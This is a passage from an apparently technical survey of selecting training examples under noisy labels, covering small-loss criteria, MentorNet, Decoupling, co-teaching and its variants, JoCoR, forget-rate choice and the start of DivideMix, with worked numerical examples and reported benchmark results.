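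This explanation doesn't depend on the order in which networks fit labels. It applies to any network that has learned how often each class receives each label, and memorization matters only because it eventually moves a real network out of that state. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that label noise depends only on the class. The ideal network treats all inputs of a class alike, so the theory doesn't cover hard examples. It also excludes a supervisor that always gives the same label to the same input. With such a supervisor, the student with the lowest expected loss would reproduce every hard label, right or wrong, with a loss of zero. Gui and colleagues leave input-dependent noise to future work. For weak labels, whether a low loss indicates a correct label depends largely on whether the student can learn to predict the supervisor's errors.

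### Comparing losses within a class

The theorem applies only to comparisons between examples with the same given label. With three or more classes, a wrong label of one class can have a lower loss than a correct label of another, even for the ideal network. Suppose 40% of cat photographs are labelled "cat", 30% "dog" and 30% "fox". Dogs are labelled "dog" 55% of the time and "fox" 45%, and foxes are labelled "fox" 90% of the time and "dog" 10%. This noise is diagonally dominant, but a correct "cat" label has a loss of 0.92, while a dog mislabelled "fox" has a loss of 0.80. Ranking the whole dataset by loss would therefore select the mislabelled dog before the correctly labelled cat. Among the examples labelled "fox", the correct labels rank first, because foxes have a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.80 for dogs and 1.20 for cats.

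Gui and colleagues therefore revise the criterion in two ways. They average each example's loss over all epochs of a training run, because the loss fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and they rank examples separately for each given label. They keep slightly less than the estimated share of correct labels from each class, with an adjustment to preserve the balance between classes, and then train on the selected examples.

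To compare purity fairly, they had every method keep the same share of CIFAR-10, equal to the overall share of correct labels:

| Noise | Labels correct before selection | Co-teaching | Mean loss, one ranking | Mean loss, ranked within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50% redrawn at random | 55% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Pair flips, 40% | 60% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Flips between similar classes, 40% in five of ten classes | 80% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 95.0% |

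Ranking within each class makes almost no difference when all classes have the same error rate. It adds three points when errors are concentrated in half of the classes, as expected from the theory. The comparison with co-teaching is harder to interpret because co-teaching also uses two networks and selects examples while it trains.

The experiments also support the need for diagonal dominance. When Gui and colleagues raised the rate of pair flips to 50% and 60%, many wrong labels had a lower loss than correct ones.

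The improvement in purity led to a smaller improvement in accuracy. With a 40% rate of flips between similar classes, the revised criterion reached 87.9% at its best epoch, compared with 80.6% for co-teaching and 86.6% for ordinary training on all the labels. By the last epoch, ordinary training had fitted many wrong labels and its accuracy had fallen to 75.8%, while the revised criterion was still at 87.9%. On WebVision, a collection of web photographs with roughly 20% naturally occurring label errors, the revised criterion scored 65.6%, co-teaching 63.6% and ordinary training 58.2%.

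The best cut-off also varied with the noise. In a version of the method that reuses the rejected images without their labels, accuracy under 40% pair flips was 90.8% when the method kept 48% of the data and 85.2% when it kept 60%. Discarding more helped because relatively many of the selected images had wrong labels. For flips between similar classes, accuracy rose slightly as the method discarded more and then fell.

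### Hard correct labels and easy wrong ones

The criterion makes two kinds of mistake, and neither is spread evenly over the data. One is discarding correct labels on inputs that are hard for the student, either because they lie between classes or because few other examples resemble them. *Self-Filtering* (2022) says that sorting by loss mixes correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes with mislabelled ones, and reports that discarding these correctly labelled examples seriously harms performance on new data.

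The size of this problem depends on the task. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) scores each example by its margin, averaged over training. The margin is the network's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative value means that the given label scored lower, on average, than the highest-scoring other class. On CIFAR-10, most examples with negative values were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of photographs among a hundred classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had negative values.

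Small-loss selection is especially risky for rare classes. In Li and Wang's skin-lesion data, the most common diagnosis has about 54 times as many images as the rarest. With 40% of labels changed to similar diagnoses, co-teaching recognised no test images from the three rarest classes, one of which is a malignant cancer. Ordinary training recognised between 50% and 72% of them. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was still 68.1%, which hides the failure. The failure occurred with all three pretrained models used to supply the image features. On blood-cell images with a much milder imbalance, co-teaching reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 94.1%, against 82.3% for ordinary training.

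Li and Wang attribute the failure to ranking all classes together, because common classes fill the low-loss end and flipped labels raise the losses of rare classes further. Ranking within each class, as Gui and colleagues do, would keep a whole diagnosis from being dropped from the selected data. It wouldn't protect a rare type of image within a class, because nobody has labelled the types.

The opposite mistake is to keep a wrong label because the input looks typical of the wrong class. A photograph of a pale, long-haired dog with the label "cat" may resemble the cats in the dataset more than the dogs. The student can then fit the wrong label without memorizing it. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) study mislabeled examples whose wrong labels the network already predicts early in training, in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*. They find that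 these examples lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of their true class in the network's internal representation.

They also find that such examples do more harm than other mislabelled ones. In the 1,000-label example, the 50 of the original 250 wrong labels that remain in the selection are those to which the student assigns the highest probability, so they could do more damage than their number suggests. Purity would not reveal this, because it counts all wrong labels equally.

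### Sewer inspections

Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (*When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*, 2024) tested the criterion on labels from water companies' routine sewer inspections, in which an operator records the defects in each image from a remote-controlled camera. Operators differ in how they name the same defect, and a recorded defect may not be visible in its image because the camera doesn't capture the whole pipe. An image can show several defects, so the task is a set of yes-or-no decisions, one for each type of defect. The researchers adapted co-teaching to select individual decisions.

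They first ran a controlled experiment on 2,100 aerial photographs with 17 categories of content, such as vehicles. In one condition, they flipped 20% of the yes-or-no labels at random. In another, they also flipped 20%, but changed a fixed share of the "yes" labels in each category to "no" and the same number of "no" labels to "yes", so that each category appeared as common as before. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images for each category.

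| Training method | Random flips | Flips that preserve category frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Co-teaching | 72.8 | 41.9 |
| Only the correct labels | 79.9 | 78.5 |

Training on the original labels scored 80.9, and perfect selection would have recovered nearly all the lost performance in both conditions. Selection by loss recovered most of it under random flips but almost none under frequency-preserving flips. As the forget rate rose, purity climbed to 98% under random flips. Under frequency-preserving flips, it levelled off just below 85%, not far above the 80% that random selection would give, while coverage kept falling. The best result came from discarding only about 5% of the labels.

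Gui and colleagues' condition probably explains this. Only about one label in five is a "yes", so flipping 20% of all labels while keeping the number of "yes" labels constant means removing half of the true ones. An object that is present in the image is then as likely to be marked absent as present, so its correct label is no longer the most common one and diagonal dominance narrowly fails. Random flips at 20% easily meet the condition, since every label keeps its correct value 80% of the time. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

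For the real inspections, Chelouche and colleagues used 249,093 images from 175,011 reports. To make the test reliable, eight experts relabelled 6,131 of the test images, with three experts for each image. Co-teaching scored 55.7 and ordinary training 56.0. A method that also corrected labels and used a separate error rate for each defect reached 56.6. Chelouche and colleagues infer that real errors resemble the frequency-preserving flips more than the random ones. The result is consistent with that inference but doesn't establish it, because nobody knows which training labels were wrong, so the purity of the selection is unknown. They also report no repeated runs for this dataset, so the 0.3-point difference between co-teaching and ordinary training is best treated as no improvement.

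### Loss histories

An example's past losses might indicate whether its label is correct more reliably than a single loss. Gui and colleagues use the simplest summary of them, the mean. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) combines an average that resists outliers with a bonus for examples that the method has seldom selected. The bonus gives hard but correctly labelled examples a chance to enter the training set. It starts small because mislabelled examples are also seldom selected and would benefit from it.

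Pickler and colleagues compared many such records on image and tabular data. No method was always best, but averaging the network's probabilities over all epochs and then computing the margin was consistently near the top. In a two-class task, margin and loss computed from those averages rank examples in the same order, so any advantage there would have to come from the averaging. The choice of epochs also matters. In Baygorrea and Gomes's noisiest runs, averages that extended into the memorization phase were much worse at separating correct from incorrect labels.

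Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, use the direction in which the loss moves. For each image, their method stores four running averages of the network's predictions, from long-term to recent. After each epoch t, the most recent average becomes

new average = (t − 3)/(t + 1) × old average + 4/(t + 1) × current prediction

At epoch 19, for example, the current prediction has a weight of 20%. The method also mixes the next more recent average into each older one, with weights of 15%, 10% and 5%. These averages summarise the whole history without storing a prediction for every epoch. The method does this for a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of each image.

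It then computes the loss of the given label under each average. A label passes if its loss falls at every step from the oldest average to the newest for both versions of the image. A passing label counts as clean if the predictions for the two versions also agree at all four stages, and as a boundary case otherwise. Labels that fail count as noisy. The network trains normally on the clean group, uses a loss less sensitive to errors on the boundary group, and learns from the noisy group's images without using their labels.

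The rule has no loss threshold, so a hard example can pass while its loss is still high. A loss that falls from 2.5 to 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 passes, as does one that falls from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the loss on a wrong label also falls once the network starts to memorize it, and the rule does not distinguish this from slow learning of a correct label.

With 40% input-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, *ChronoSelect* reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for the best earlier method it was compared with. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, it scored slightly lower than that method, at 69.4% against 69.6%. Wang and colleagues also switched off parts of their method under 40% noise on CIFAR-10. Training on all labels gave 68.0%, training on the clean group alone gave 92.5%, and using all three groups gave 96.1%. Selection therefore helps a great deal, even when the errors depend on the input. But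 the paper does not compare the four-part history with a single loss reading in an otherwise identical method, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the history.

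## Selection with a second network: MentorNet, co-teaching and JoCoR

### Self-confirming selection

When a network selects its own training examples by loss, its earlier selections affect the predictions from which that loss is computed. Suppose it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51, which may be low enough for the network to keep the example and train on it. By the next epoch the probability might be 0.8 and the loss 0.22, so the network is even more likely to keep the example. If a correct label starts at a probability of 0.3, its loss of 1.20 keeps the example out of the update, so the network can learn to predict that label only through other examples. This feedback is self-confirming selection, and the methods below add a second network largely to interrupt it.

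Han and colleagues compare the problem to boosting and active learning, older techniques in which a model's current predictions also affect what it learns from next. A few wrong examples can do a lot of damage there too. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2020) flipped 45% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a neighbouring class and measured how strongly the mislabelled photographs affected the last layer of the network. The effect was larger, and grew faster, when one network selected for itself than when two networks exchanged their selections.

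### MentorNet

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, treat selection as a matter of weighting. Each example i has a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

Σ vᵢ ℓᵢ + G(v)

over the weights and the network's parameters together. (This leaves out a constant factor and a standard penalty on large parameters.) Without the function G, the minimum would be to give every example a weight of zero. G rewards including examples, and its form determines which ones the network trains on.

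The simplest choice is G(v) = −λ Σ vᵢ, which gives an older method called self-paced learning. Example i then contributes vᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) to the total, so the best weight is 1 if its loss is below λ and 0 if its loss is above λ. This is the small-loss criterion with λ as the cut-off. Self-paced learning normally raises λ during training, so that the network starts with easy examples and adds harder ones. Co-teaching instead starts with all the examples and reduces the number it uses as training proceeds.

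Jiang and colleagues also use a softer rule, in which the weight is 1 up to a loss of λ₁, then falls linearly to 0 at λ₁ + λ₂. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, an example with a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.5. The softer rule was not consistently better than the hard cut-off.

Their main proposal is to learn the rule with a second network, the mentor. The mentor receives each example's loss, the difference between that loss and a running average for recent batches, the example's given label, and how far training has progressed. It outputs the example's weight. Jiang and colleagues trained the mentor on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose true labels they knew, teaching it to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. They retrained it twice as the student improved. The mentor can take in each example's losses over several epochs, but in the experiments with artificial noise it received only the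 current loss.

The student in the main experiments was ResNet-101, an image network with 84 million parameters. In the table, the noise rate is the share of labels redrawn at random from all the classes, so the share of wrong labels is slightly lower.

| Dataset and noise rate | All labels | Self-paced | Learned mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 82% | 89% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 69% | 85% | 89% |
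| CIFAR-10, 80% | 18% | 28% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 45% | 55% | 68% |

The learned mentor raised the accuracy of a much smaller student, with 1.7 million parameters, only from 73% to 76% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. That student could fit only 83% of its training images even when all the labels were correct, so it probably memorized fewer wrong labels even without the mentor.

Training the learned mentor requires some examples whose labels are marked as right or wrong. The CIFAR-100 result is therefore the most interesting one for weak supervision, because the mentor was trained on CIFAR-10 and then applied to CIFAR-100 without using any of its true labels. A developer could train a mentor on tasks where true labels exist and use it on tasks where they don't. But the two image collections are very similar, and Jiang and colleagues corrupted both in the same way, so the experiment gives little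 indication of how a mentor would perform on other kinds of label errors.

The baseline called "MentorNet" in later papers is often the self-paced version, which uses no mentor network and no clean labels. Han and colleagues use this version in their comparisons, so their MentorNet results show how well a single network performs when it selects its own training examples.

### Decoupling

*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that as a classifier improves, a growing share of its apparent mistakes are label errors. For example, if 250 of 1,000 two-class labels are wrong at random and a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, its prediction differs from the given label on about 38 of the correctly labelled examples and 238 of the mislabelled ones. If it learns only from these examples, 86% of its updates are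 towards wrong labels.

Their remedy is to train two networks and update both only on the examples in each batch for which their predicted classes differ, using the given labels. This choice doesn't depend on the labels, so random errors are as common among the chosen examples as in the whole dataset. In the example above, 25% of the updates would be towards wrong labels, compared with 86%. Decoupling therefore limits the influence of wrong labels late in training without identifying any of them.

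For a perceptron in its original sense (a single linear unit that learns from one example at a time) and random label flips, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the expected number of updates is at most

3(4K + 1)‖w\*‖² / (1 − 2μ)²

where μ is the flip rate, w\* is a set of weights that separates the true classes, and K bounds the size of the starting weights. Training therefore settles down quickly, but it may settle on a poor classifier. Two identical classifiers never disagree and so never learn anything. The same is true of any mistake that two different classifiers share. In one constructed example, the classifiers have a separate weight for every input, and random starting weights make both of them wrong on about a quarter of the inputs. They agree on those inputs and never correct them, even if every label is right. Ordinary training before the switch to disagreement greatly reduces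 the problem.

They tested the method on about 13,000 photographs of faces, with gender labels that an online service had guessed from people's first names. In the noisier version, they labelled everyone with an unrecognized name "male". Both networks trained normally for 5,000 steps, then for 25,000 steps on examples where their predictions disagreed. The first network finished with a balanced accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. Most of the difference was on women, where accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. This fits how the labels were made, since labelling unrecognized names "male" produces errors mainly on women.

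The noise in that dataset was fairly mild. Decoupling does no better than ordinary training when about half of the labels are wrong, as the CIFAR-10 results below show.

### Co-teaching

Co-teaching trains two networks using the small-loss criterion. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, then trains on the examples the other network selected. The networks have the same architecture and receive the same batches, but they start from different random weights.

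A batch of eight film reviews can illustrate the effect of the exchange. With a forget rate of 25%, each network selects six reviews. Reviews 7 and 8 have wrong labels, but nothing in either network's input marks them as wrong.

| Review | Label | Loss for network A | Loss for network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2 | correct | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 3 | correct | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 4 | correct | 0.51 | 0.92 |
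| 5 | correct | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 6 | correct | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| 8 | wrong | 1.90 | 2.30 |

1. Network A drops the two reviews with its highest losses, 5 and 8. It selects 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, including one wrong label.
2. Network B drops 7 and 8 and selects 1 to 6, all correctly labelled.
3. A trains on B's selection. It gets no further push towards the wrong label on review 7, and it trains on review 5, which it would have discarded.
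4. B trains on A's selection and so receives the wrong label on review 7.

If A had trained on its own selection, it would have fitted review 7 more closely and become more likely to select it again. The exchange prevents this, but B now trains on the wrong label. The label produces a larger gradient in B than it would have in A, because B gives it a probability of only 0.20, compared with 0.55 in A. Han and colleagues expect B to resist the error because deep networks are slow to fit wrong labels. If B still doesn't select review 7 in later rounds, A won't train on it, but if B starts to select it, both networks will.

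The share of each batch that the networks keep changes during training. At epoch T it is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/Tₖ, 1)

where τ is the forget rate and Tₖ, usually 10, is the number of epochs over which the share falls. With τ = 0.45, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 5, and 55% from epoch 10 onwards. The gradual decline takes the place of a separate warm-up, and selection is strict by the time the networks would begin to memorize wrong labels.

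Han and colleagues tried nine versions of this schedule on handwritten digits with 45% pair flips. Eight gave accuracies between 87.3% and 88.4%, and the ninth gave 75.6%. Both faster and slower schedules did well, so the speed of the decline doesn't explain the low accuracy.

Sun and colleagues reran the early methods on CIFAR-10 with the nine-layer network from the co-teaching experiments. They reported accuracy and the average purity over training.

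| Method | Accuracy, symmetric 50% | Purity, symmetric 50% | Accuracy, pair 45% | Purity, pair 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 48.5% | 50.3% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| Decoupling | 45.5% | 40.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Self-paced, one network | 70.9% | 84.2% | 56.1% | 68.1% |
| Co-teaching | 73.5% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

The accuracies are close to those Han and colleagues had reported for the same methods. Under symmetric flips, most of the gain comes from selecting by loss, and the second network adds less than three points, compared with almost 17 under pair flips. At a lower symmetric flip rate of 20%, Han and colleagues found co-teaching only slightly ahead of the self-paced method (82.3% against 80.8%). A method that estimates how often each class receives each label and corrects the loss accordingly did better than both, at 84.6%, but it reached only 6.6% under pair flips.

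Under symmetric flips, co-teaching was more accurate than a single network even though its selections were no cleaner. Han and colleagues saw the same on handwritten digits. Exchanging selections must therefore do something other than filter the labels better. Sun and colleagues suggest that it varies which wrong labels influence each network, so their effects partly cancel over time instead of accumulating in one direction.

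The data Decoupling selected was less pure than the unselected data. Once both networks have learned the common patterns, they agree on most of the correctly labelled images. The remaining disagreements are probably concentrated on images whose wrong labels only one network has memorized.

### Co-teaching+

The exchange is useful only while the two networks differ. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits and measured the distance between their predicted probabilities. With co-teaching, the distance shrank steadily. Both networks learn from nearly the same examples, so their losses become similar and their selections converge. If both select the same examples, exchanging them changes nothing, and each network trains on the examples it would have selected for itself.

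Under Decoupling, the two networks remained different from each other. The perceptron analysis by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggests a reason. In that analysis, the two classifiers update only when they disagree, and both make exactly the same update, so the difference between their weights never changes. Two deep networks don't make identical updates, but they also don't train on the examples they agree about, and training on those would draw them closer.

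Co-teaching+ combines co-teaching with selection by disagreement. Both networks predict a class for every example in the batch, and only the examples on which they disagree are kept. Each network then selects the lowest-loss examples from this smaller set, and the other trains on them. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues ran ordinary co-teaching for the first 20 epochs before adding the disagreement step. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, they waited until epoch 100 of 200.

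Co-teaching+ had higher reported accuracy than co-teaching on CIFAR-10 under symmetric and pair flips. It was also more accurate on a collection of news texts with seven topics, one of the few tests of these methods on language. On the 200-class collection, it scored 41.2% against co-teaching's 37.1% under 50% symmetric flips, but 26.5% against 27.4% under 45% pair flips.

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce co-teaching+'s advantage over co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with a different network. In *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, the two methods were about equal at 20% symmetric flips, but co-teaching+ was 14 points worse at 50%. The researchers attribute this to having few examples left after two rounds of filtering, many of them with wrong labels.

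Two-class tasks, such as those of Burns and colleagues, create a further difficulty, and Yu and colleagues did not test any. When two networks disagree about a two-class example, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right on half of the disagreements, however accurate they are on the other examples. Suppose 75% of the weak labels are correct and the errors are random. Among the disagreements, a network's predictions then match half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones, so the labels they match are still only 75% correct, the same as before selection. Differences in confidence might improve on this, but agreement with the label, on which ordinary small-loss selection largely depends, does not help. The problem is smaller with ten classes and symmetric flips, because a wrong label rarely matches a network's wrong prediction.

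### JoCoR

Wei and colleagues reverse the idea behind co-teaching+ and train the networks to agree. Their method, JoCoR, is short for joint training with co-regularization. It gives each example a single joint loss,

ℓ = (1 − λ)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + λ[KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the given label, and p₁ and p₂ are their predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The joint loss adds the divergence in both directions, which penalizes the networks for making different predictions. In each batch, JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss and updates both networks on them together. The share of examples it keeps follows nearly the same schedule as in co-teaching.

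They give two reasons for preferring agreement. First, the penalty discards no examples, while updating only on disagreements discards many. Second, following earlier work on training several models with few labels, they expect different models to agree about most examples but seldom on the same wrong answer, so agreement is a sign that a label is correct. This second reason is weaker in a two-class task, because there is only one wrong answer and two networks that are both wrong always agree.

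The weight λ matters more than the formula suggests. The table gives the joint loss for a review labelled "positive" in three situations.

| Probabilities of "positive" from the two networks | Joint loss, λ = 0.5 | Joint loss, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 (both accept the label) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 (they disagree) | 1.57 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 (both reject the label) | 2.30 | 0.23 |

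At λ = 0.5, the label that both networks reject has the highest loss, as it should. At λ = 0.95, its loss is well below that of the label they disagree about, because the joint loss now mostly measures whether the networks agree with each other. Yet of the four values Wei and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, 0.95 gave the best purity and accuracy. Training with such a heavy penalty probably makes the two networks very similar, so the divergence is small for nearly every example and the ranking depends on the losses on the label. They chose λ using a validation set with clean labels, or a low-loss subset when the validation labels were noisy.

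Their CIFAR-10 experiments used a seven-layer network, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. They did not test pair flips across all classes. In the last column, 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes are flipped to a similar class, so 20% of all labels are wrong.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 80% | Similar classes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
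| All labels | 69.2% | 42.7% | 16.2% | 69.4% |
| Decoupling | 69.3% | 40.2% | 15.3% | 68.7% |
| Co-teaching | 78.2% | 71.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | 78.7% | 57.1% | 24.2% | 68.8% |
| JoCoR | 85.7% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 76.4% |

JoCoR also had the highest purity, though its lead in accuracy at 80% noise is well within the variation between runs. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Wei and colleagues set λ to zero at 50% symmetric noise, so the networks still selected examples by their combined loss but were no longer rewarded for agreeing. Purity was higher than with co-teaching, but accuracy was about the same and also peaked and then declined. So the exchange of examples is not essential, and adding the two losses seems to work as well. The agreement term prevented the later decline in accuracy.

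The differences were much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. At the best epoch, ordinary training reached 67.2%, co-teaching 69.2% and JoCoR 70.3%. Co-teaching+ did much worse than ordinary training, at 59.3%.

These were leading results for a short time. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists DivideMix at 74.8% on Clothing1M. DivideMix also uses two networks but learns from the rejected images as well. The paper's own method reaches 74.9% by first training two networks separately, with a technique that limits how much detail each can store, and then finetuning them with co-teaching. Both figures rely on balancing the classes during training, which the earlier results did not. The paper also reports the accuracy of its two networks combined. Combining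 two networks usually helps even when the labels are clean, so part of the improvement from co-teaching comes from averaging.

### Independent and shared mistakes

The third premise of small-loss selection is that a second network can catch the first one's mistakes. How well this works depends on how much the two networks' mistakes differ. In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 weak labels are wrong. If two networks each keep 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, each keeps 50 wrong labels.

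If the mistakes are independent, network B keeps 20% of the 50 wrong labels that A keeps, which is 10. When A trains on B's selection, only these 10 reinforce mistakes that A was already making. If B keeps exactly the same wrong labels as A, all 50 come back. In between, the probability that both networks keep a given wrong label is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is 0.2, the share of wrong labels that each network keeps, and ρ is the correlation between their choices. The last column of the table assumes that their choices on correct labels have the same correlation.

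| Correlation ρ | A's 50 mistakes that B returns | Wrong labels new to A | Purity of B's selection | Purity of labels that both keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 40 | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 50 | 0 | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The purity of what A trains on is the same in every row. In a single round, the exchange only replaces some of A's mistakes with B's. This fits the CIFAR-10 results under symmetric flips, where co-teaching improved accuracy but not purity. Purity can improve only in later rounds, if the networks avoid reinforcing their mistakes and so become better at ranking labels.

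If the two networks made independent mistakes, keeping only the labels that both select would immediately raise purity but reduce coverage from 80% to 64%. Neither would change if their mistakes were identical.

Sun and colleagues describe the same condition in terms of gradients. They divide each network's update into four parts, according to whether the labels are correct and whether the networks agree on selecting them. Exchanging examples changes the part from wrong labels that the networks disagree on selecting. Wrong labels that both networks select affect both updates as they did without the exchange.

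Their method, which uses three to thirteen networks, gives some evidence of how independent the networks' mistakes are in practice. Later in training, each network learns only from examples that all the others have selected. With thirteen networks and 45% pair flips, a network then trains on a wrongly labeled example only if the other twelve have all selected it. If their mistakes were independent, this would almost never happen. Yet purity averaged 88.1%, compared with 82.7% for three networks. The average includes the early epochs, when the networks still trained on most of the data, but these are too few to account for so many wrong labels. Even networks with different random starting weights seem to share many of their mistakes.

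The second network nevertheless helped most under pair flips, where one might expect the networks to share more mistakes. One possible reason is that a single network selects poorly under pair flips, so there is more to gain. Another is that the mislabelled cat images are chosen at random, so the two networks can fit different ones even though all of them get the same wrong label. The networks have less room to differ when errors depend on the input. If a weak supervisor mislabels every negative review that contains many words of praise, both networks can learn that pattern, and then neither will filter out the other's mistakes.

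None of these experiments includes errors of that kind. They also rely on different random starting weights to make the networks differ, but two students finetuned from one pretrained checkpoint would start with mostly the same weights.

### Where the forget rate comes from

Co-teaching, co-teaching+ and JoCoR all need a forget rate. In experiments with artificial noise, the researchers set it to the share of labels they had flipped. They suggest estimating this share from a validation set when it is unknown. Only rough estimates exist for datasets with naturally occurring errors. Li and Zhu give 38.5% for Clothing1M and 8% for ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of easily confused animals.

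Han and colleagues tested wrong forget rates on handwritten digits:

| Noise | Half the true rate | Three quarters | True rate | One and a quarter times | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 45% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

Setting the discard rate too low hurt performance when almost half of the labels were wrong, because the networks then had to keep many of them. Discarding 25% more examples than were mislabeled added about 2 to 10 points over discarding at the true noise rate, presumably because the extra discards raised the purity of the remaining data. Discarding 50% more helped only at the lowest noise level. When noise was heavy, it left the networks with too little data.

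Yu and colleagues also recommend discarding a larger share of examples than the estimated noise rate when the label noise is real rather than synthetic, because the estimate may be too low. In their second schedule, the forget rate rises to τ by epoch 10 and then slowly to 2τ by the end. With τ = 0.3, the networks keep 70% of the examples at epoch 10 and 40% at epoch 200. Chen and colleagues treat the rate as a setting to tune. They used 0.3 for Clothing1M, which is below that dataset's estimated share of wrong labels, and 0.2 for ANIMAL-10N, which is well above that dataset's estimated share.

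Weak-to-strong training has an advantage here because a developer can measure the weak supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor answers 75% of held-out questions correctly, about 25% of its labels should be wrong. With 500 held-out questions, this estimate would usually be within four percentage points of the truth. The questions must be new to the supervisor, because it is likely to do better on questions it trained on.

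They must also resemble the questions the student will train on, which is harder to arrange in the situation the experiments imitate. A person overseeing a more capable system can check her accuracy only on questions whose answers someone knows. If she makes more mistakes on the other questions, the estimate of her error rate will be too low, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate when many labels are wrong.

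Error rates can also differ between classes, which a single overall rate doesn't show. The earlier supervisor labels 80% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones "positive". If there are equally many of each, about 27% of its "positive" labels and 22% of its "negative" labels are wrong. A developer can measure both figures on the same held-out questions. The gap is sometimes far larger. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* classifies telescope images as real events, such as exploding stars, or artefacts. The researchers insert simulated stars into images, so every "real" label is correct. They label all the ordinary detections "artefact", although some are real events. Only the "artefact" class contains errors, and they adapt co-teaching to allow for this.

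Co-teaching discards the same share of every batch, but the share of wrong labels varies between batches even when the overall noise rate is known exactly. If 25% of labels are wrong, about three quarters of batches of 128 contain between 27 and 37 wrong labels, so discarding 32 is usually close. In a batch of eight, the method would always discard two, although about one batch in ten has no wrong labels and a similar share has four or more.

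## DivideMix: sorting by a mixture model and reusing the rejected examples

Co-teaching and its variants leave an example out of training entirely when its loss is high. But a review or photograph with a wrong label is still a good input, so several later methods discard the label and keep the input as unlabelled data. Li and Zhu present this as a remedy for the main drawback of selection, a smaller training set.

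Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. By 2019 it worked well enough on images to make it attractive to discard doubtful labels and keep the images. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with only 250 labels and used the other images unlabelled. The error rate was 11.1%, compared with 4.2% for the same network with all 50,000 labels and 36.0% for the next best semi-supervised method. A developer who can find a small set of correct labels may therefore lose little by discarding the rest. However, the 250 labels were all correct, and a set selected by low loss will include some wrong ones.

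### A mixture model of the losses

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, replaced the fixed forget rate with a statistical model of the losses. After each epoch, their method computes the loss of every training example and describes the distribution as a sum of two curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones:

p(ℓ) = π₁p₁(ℓ) + π₂p₂(ℓ)

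Here π₁ and π₂ are the shares of examples in the two groups of this two-component mixture model. The model is fitted by expectation-maximization, which doesn't require knowing which labels are correct. It alternates between computing the probability that each example's loss came from each curve and using those probabilities as weights to re-estimate each curve's position, width and share. Arazo and colleagues ran ten rounds after each epoch. Song and colleagues point out that the average probability of belonging to the high-loss group is an estimate of the noise rate, so the user doesn't have to supply one.

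The method discards no examples. It trains the network towards a blend of the given label and the class that the network currently predicts:

target = w × given label + (1 − w) × predicted class

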